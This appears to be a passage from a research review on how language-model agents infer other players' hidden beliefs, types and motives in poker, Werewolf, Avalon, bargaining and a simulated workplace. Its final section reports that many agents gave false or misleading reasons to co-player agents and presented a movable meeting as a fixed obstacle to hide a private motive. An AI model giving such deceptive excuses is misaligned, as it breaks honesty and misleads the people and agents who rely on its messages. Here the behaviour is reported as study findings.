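When A lends to B and B returns the favour, A may have inferred B's plan correctly or may just have been lucky. For a sound test of A's inference, the experimenter needs to know B's plan, compare A's belief about it with the probabilities an ideal Bayesian observer would reach from the same actions, and score that belief separately from A's decision.

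In the earlier example, after one overdraw in ten rounds, A should assign a probability of 0.86 to B being a sharer, which is high enough to lend. If A instead states a probability of 0.60 and lends anyway, it makes the right decision, so its payoff alone doesn't reveal its two mistakes. Its stated probability is too low by 0.26, and its decision doesn't follow from that probability, because at 0.60 the loan loses 0.2 on average.

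In *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026), Kingston, Singh and Blair tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The models played five small games of hidden information, such as simplified poker and Liar's Dice, against four programs. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate request, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding, such as a card. The researchers compared the model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. This comparison is exact for only one of the four programs.

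Without memory, the models stated probabilities that were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average, about as much as A's in the example. These probabilities were only 16% to 29% of the way from a uniform guess to the Bayesian answer. The models gave 39% to 53% of their probability to actions that were best responses to their own stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for choosing at random. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy depends on the situation, the model's action never depended on it. However, the requests for beliefs and for actions described the opponent differently, so a model may have acted on a belief other than the one it stated.

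A test can also show where an agent's inference goes wrong. *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026) describes one in which a model forecasts a simulated opponent's next action. The test scores the forecast against the opponent's true action probability and measures the payoff separately. In some versions, the model is also given the opponent's type or beliefs, which it would normally have to infer. If it forecasts well only with this information, it can predict what a known opponent will do but has trouble inferring the opponent's type or beliefs.

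### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs it states

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which came out in 2024 and 2025, on three kinds of game:

- In 800 matrix games, the model read a record of up to 30 rounds against a program that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities.
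- In 400 hands of poker, three language models each held one private card from a deck of 20.
- In 230 games of The Chameleon, four language models gave one-word clues about a secret word that one of them didn't know, then voted on which player that was.

Sobotka and colleagues do not state whether the models at one table were copies of each other.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a hidden fact from a model's activations just before it acts. They also asked the model for the same fact directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks: inferring the program's strategy, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' answers were sometimes barely better than always giving the most common answer or the average. In the fifth task, finding the secret word, the models' answers were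 better, but the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activations.

This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from many games with the right answers supplied and the models did not. The researchers could also read the opponent's individual past actions from the activations, so a probe that estimates how often the opponent chose each action may do some of the averaging itself. If so, the model stores the past actions but has not computed their frequencies. This objection is weaker for a hidden card, which is not a simple average of anything in the record.

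An agent such as A has no probe for its own activations, so an accurate internal belief helps it only if that belief affects what it writes or does.

### More steps and more rounds

Sobotka and colleagues also varied how many steps of inference the model needed to tell which of two types it was facing. In the one-step version, the prompt gave each type's action probabilities, and the model had to match them to the record of play. In the two-step version, each type's probabilities differed between rounds marked blue and rounds marked red. In the three-step version, the types had different payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play before comparing that with the record.

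The larger models' beliefs were more than 75% accurate with one step and less than 65% accurate with two. With three steps, accuracy fell further or levelled off, and some results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three-step version is most like A's task, because A has to work out what a goal implies before it can use B's actions as evidence for that goal.

The models also updated less well as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the change in the models' beliefs after each action correlated with the change in log odds that Bayes' rule requires. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of the other games. In the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later. If A's updates in log odds were half the correct size,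 an overdraw by B would divide the odds that B is a sharer by 1.7 instead of 3.

Actions were easiest to read from Llama's activations in the first and last rounds of a game and hardest in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between.

In the matrix games, the models had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning. Reasoning might help most with longer chains of inference, as it did when Zhang and Sarkar's models had to infer an opponent's level.

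### From belief to action

To test whether internal beliefs affect choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered a model's activations to push it towards a particular belief. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, compared with 50% by chance, this moved the model's choices closer to those it would make if the belief were true. For gpt-oss in poker, this happened in about 50% of trials. Putting the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more, but neither method reliably raised their payoffs.

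One obstacle was the model's preference for whichever action the prompt listed first. The model often gave the best response to its internal belief a probability above 0.9 when that response was listed first, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was listed second. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it. An agent in A's position might therefore keep to its share partly because its instructions mention that option first.

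In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) studied how copies of one model use beliefs worked out by a separate program. Nine copies of deepseek-chat played Werewolf. Three were werewolves, who knew each other and chose a victim each night, while the other six tried to identify them and vote them out by day. Each copy saw only the information its role allowed. The program used handwritten rules to estimate the probability of each player's role from claims, votes and other events, and could add the main suspects to a copy's prompt.

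The good side won 20.5% of 200 games without the program's estimates and 39% of 200 matched games with them. Yet the copies chose the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. The werewolves probably lowered this figure, since their top suspect is usually a teammate they want to protect. Werewolves followed the estimates 9% of the time when only they had them, compared with 37% for the good players when only the good players had them.

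It is not clear why the estimates helped, and Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The good side won just 25% of games when only it had the estimates, compared with 31% when only the werewolves had them, which suggests that the estimates did not help mainly by letting good players find werewolves. The witch, a good player who can poison someone once, became more careful with the estimates. Only 4 of 11 poisonings then hit a good player, compared with 22 of 29 without them.

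Ignoring the program was often reasonable. When only good players had its estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random choice. A prompt that pressed the copies to follow the top suspect raised how often they did so from 25% to 28% and did not increase the good side's wins. Low agreement between beliefs and actions is therefore a clearer sign of failure when the belief strongly favours one answer.

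### Hidden roles and help from a solver

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, November 2025) compared language models with a constraint solver, a program that searches for answers consistent with a set of rules. Both had to infer the players' roles from public records of Avalon and Mafia, so the models were observers with no co-players. In Avalon, a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions. Mafia closely resembles Werewolf.

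The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the record into constraints. If two players secretly sabotaged a mission, for instance, at least two members of the mission's team must be evil.
2. The solver removes every assignment of roles that breaks a firm constraint.
3. It scores the remaining assignments. Agreement with a player's explicit claim multiplies the score by a large factor, while agreement with a weaker hint, such as a vote, adds a small amount.
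4. It divides each score by the total to get a probability.

The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to a player's true role in games where no good player lied about their role. Merlin is a good player who knows who is evil, and mafia members know each other.

| Method | Avalon, outside observer | Avalon, as Merlin | Mafia, outside observer | Mafia, as a mafia member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
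| Random guess that fits the known facts | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini, shown the solver's answer | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Solver | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o mini did worse than random guessing in every column. This is most striking in the last column, where a mafia member already knows everyone's role and has nothing to infer. Even when GPT-4o mini had the solver's correct answer, it did not simply repeat it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.15 or 0.16 as outside observers of Avalon. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

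A could divide the work similarly, interpreting B's messages itself and using a short program to calculate the odds. But giving explicit claims such heavy weight would be risky if B had a reason to lie. Good players made false role claims in only four of the games with dialogue, too few to show how the solver handles them.

Training can improve this kind of inference considerably. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues gave models partial records of Avalon and Werewolf games and rewarded them for identifying hidden teams or werewolves. The table shows accuracy early and late in training.

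| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 78% | 46% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% → 71% | 47% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% → 70% | 33% → 44% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% → 69% | 29% → 50% |

Rewarding only wins was much less reliable. In these runs, one model learned while fixed language models controlled the other players. Its win rate in Werewolf rose as high as 88% but ended at 38%. A win depends on many things besides inference, so a model can't learn from a win alone which of its conclusions were right. The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, a role in which the model improved steadily. The Assassin can win the game for the evil side by identifying Merlin, so a correct inference leads directly to a win.

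Training also changed how Qwen2.5-7B used accumulating evidence. Early in training, its accuracy in Avalon fell from 58% at the first mission to 48% at the second and 41% at the third. By the end of training, the figures were 71%, 85% and 80%. A similar measure in Werewolf fell from 0.42 on day one to 0.34 on day three early in training, but rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after training. Training thus reversed the early decline, which resembles the drift that Sobotka and colleagues found.

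Zhang and colleagues then trained a single policy to play every good role in Werewolf, so that copies with different private information worked as a team. The rewards covered both identifying roles and getting others to vote as intended. In nine-player games against werewolves run by nine other models, the team's win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. The team was much weaker at identifying roles, scoring between 0.52 and 0.64 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a player finds every werewolf and accuses nobody else. Copies that vote together can evidently win often with mediocre inference, so win rates are a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. The study also has no Bayesian benchmark for these games, so it is hard to tell how much better the team could have done with the same evidence.

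### Predicting an agent built on the same model

A usually needs to know what B will do next more than it needs a label for B's type. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, May 2026) tested such predictions on 91 agents from a student competition. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, but they had different prompts, control logic and fallback rules. They bargained over how to split a sum of money or negotiated the price of an item. The predictor's input included up to 16 earlier games by the same agent, but not its prompt or code.

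One predictor was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the earlier games and the current one and predicted the agent's next move. Another was a statistical model for tabular data, which used the offers, the state of the game and a summary of the dialogue. A third also used activations from a small language model that had read the same game. The next table shows how well each predictor, given 16 earlier games, predicted whether an agent would accept an offer. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

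| Predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Statistical model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical model with a small model's activations | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In negotiation, Gemini scored 0.49 with no earlier games, so running on the same model as its targets did not by itself help it predict them. It needed to see how an agent had behaved. It was worse at predicting the size of an agent's next offer, and in bargaining its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average offer, even after 16 games.

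The comparison tests more than inference, because the statistical model also learned from up to 3,000 decisions by agents built on other models. Some of the students' agents relied partly on ordinary code, which Gemini couldn't predict by considering what it would do itself. But A may face the same difficulty if B's user has put rules or filters around the model. As in Sobotka and colleagues' study, activations were more useful than answers, since the small model's activations improved the predictions more than its guess about whether the agent would accept did.

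The experiment tested only predictions of moves, so a good score doesn't show that the predictor knew what an agent was trying to achieve. Recognising a whole strategy comes closer to inferring a plan. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When the players were programs that made a mistake 5% of the time, the best classifier was right about 94% of the time.

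They then applied this classifier to ten-round games between language-model agents. In games where the classifier was more than 90% confident, GPT-4o appeared to play win-stay, lose-shift in 34% of cases and to defect unconditionally in 10%. The accuracy of these figures is unknown because nobody knew what strategy, if any, GPT-4o was following. The classifier also had to choose one of four strategies, even for an agent that followed none of them. And if both players cooperate throughout, three of the four strategies produce the same actions. Huynh and colleagues addressed this overlap by adding rules that listed every strategy consistent with a record.

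### Guessing a reason that another agent hides

Most of the accuracy scores above come from small or older models. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a situation much like A and B's. Five copies of one model acted for different employees of a simulated company and had to divide up tasks by messaging on Slack. Each copy could read its own user's private messages. Two users, Alice and Carol, had to take different tasks, one of which meant working with a colleague, Bob. Both wanted to avoid Bob because of past harassment. They had confided this to other colleagues but not to each other, and their agents had instructions to keep private matters private. Another agent kept asking for reasons.

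Alice's agent therefore knew that Alice wanted to avoid Bob, which was the same reason Carol's agent was concealing. If it had treated its own context as a sample of the other agents' contexts, it would have had some grounds to suspect that Carol wanted to avoid him too. Taraz and colleagues report that the agents' reasoning included models of other agents' strategies and doubts about their stated motives. But the researchers scored what the agents disclosed and concealed, not how accurately they guessed each other's reasons.

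Only 16 of 70 runs with open models ended with a valid division of tasks, and none of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. These results don't establish how well the agents inferred a co-player's reasons, because an agent that guessed Carol's reason might still refuse to give way. Agents didn't always take a co-player's reason into account even when they knew it. In 105 other runs, Alice's agent wrote to Carol after reading messages in which Alice and Carol had told each other that they wanted to avoid Bob. It made a cooperative gesture in 74 of these runs, but in 26 it urged Carol to take the task with Bob without making any such gesture.

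The agents' messages were also poor evidence of what they wanted. Of 135 agents on open models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed that the other task suited Alice, who had written privately that she was unprepared for it. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misled with true statements in 11, while the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 2 and 7. On open models, 71% of agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob when their instructions didn't mention confidentiality, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a strict one. How much A can learn from B's messages may therefore depend on instructions that A can't see.

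A copy might recognise some excuses by considering when it would use them itself. In one version of the experiment, a colleague asked Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob was free. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the meeting and presented it as a fixed obstacle to working with Bob. In a control version where Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the meeting. A copy that knew the meeting was movable would therefore have good evidence of a hidden motive if it saw this excuse. Claude Sonnet 5 used the excuse in no more than 2 of 10 runs, so its absence would be little evidence that a Sonnet 5 copy had no hidden motive.
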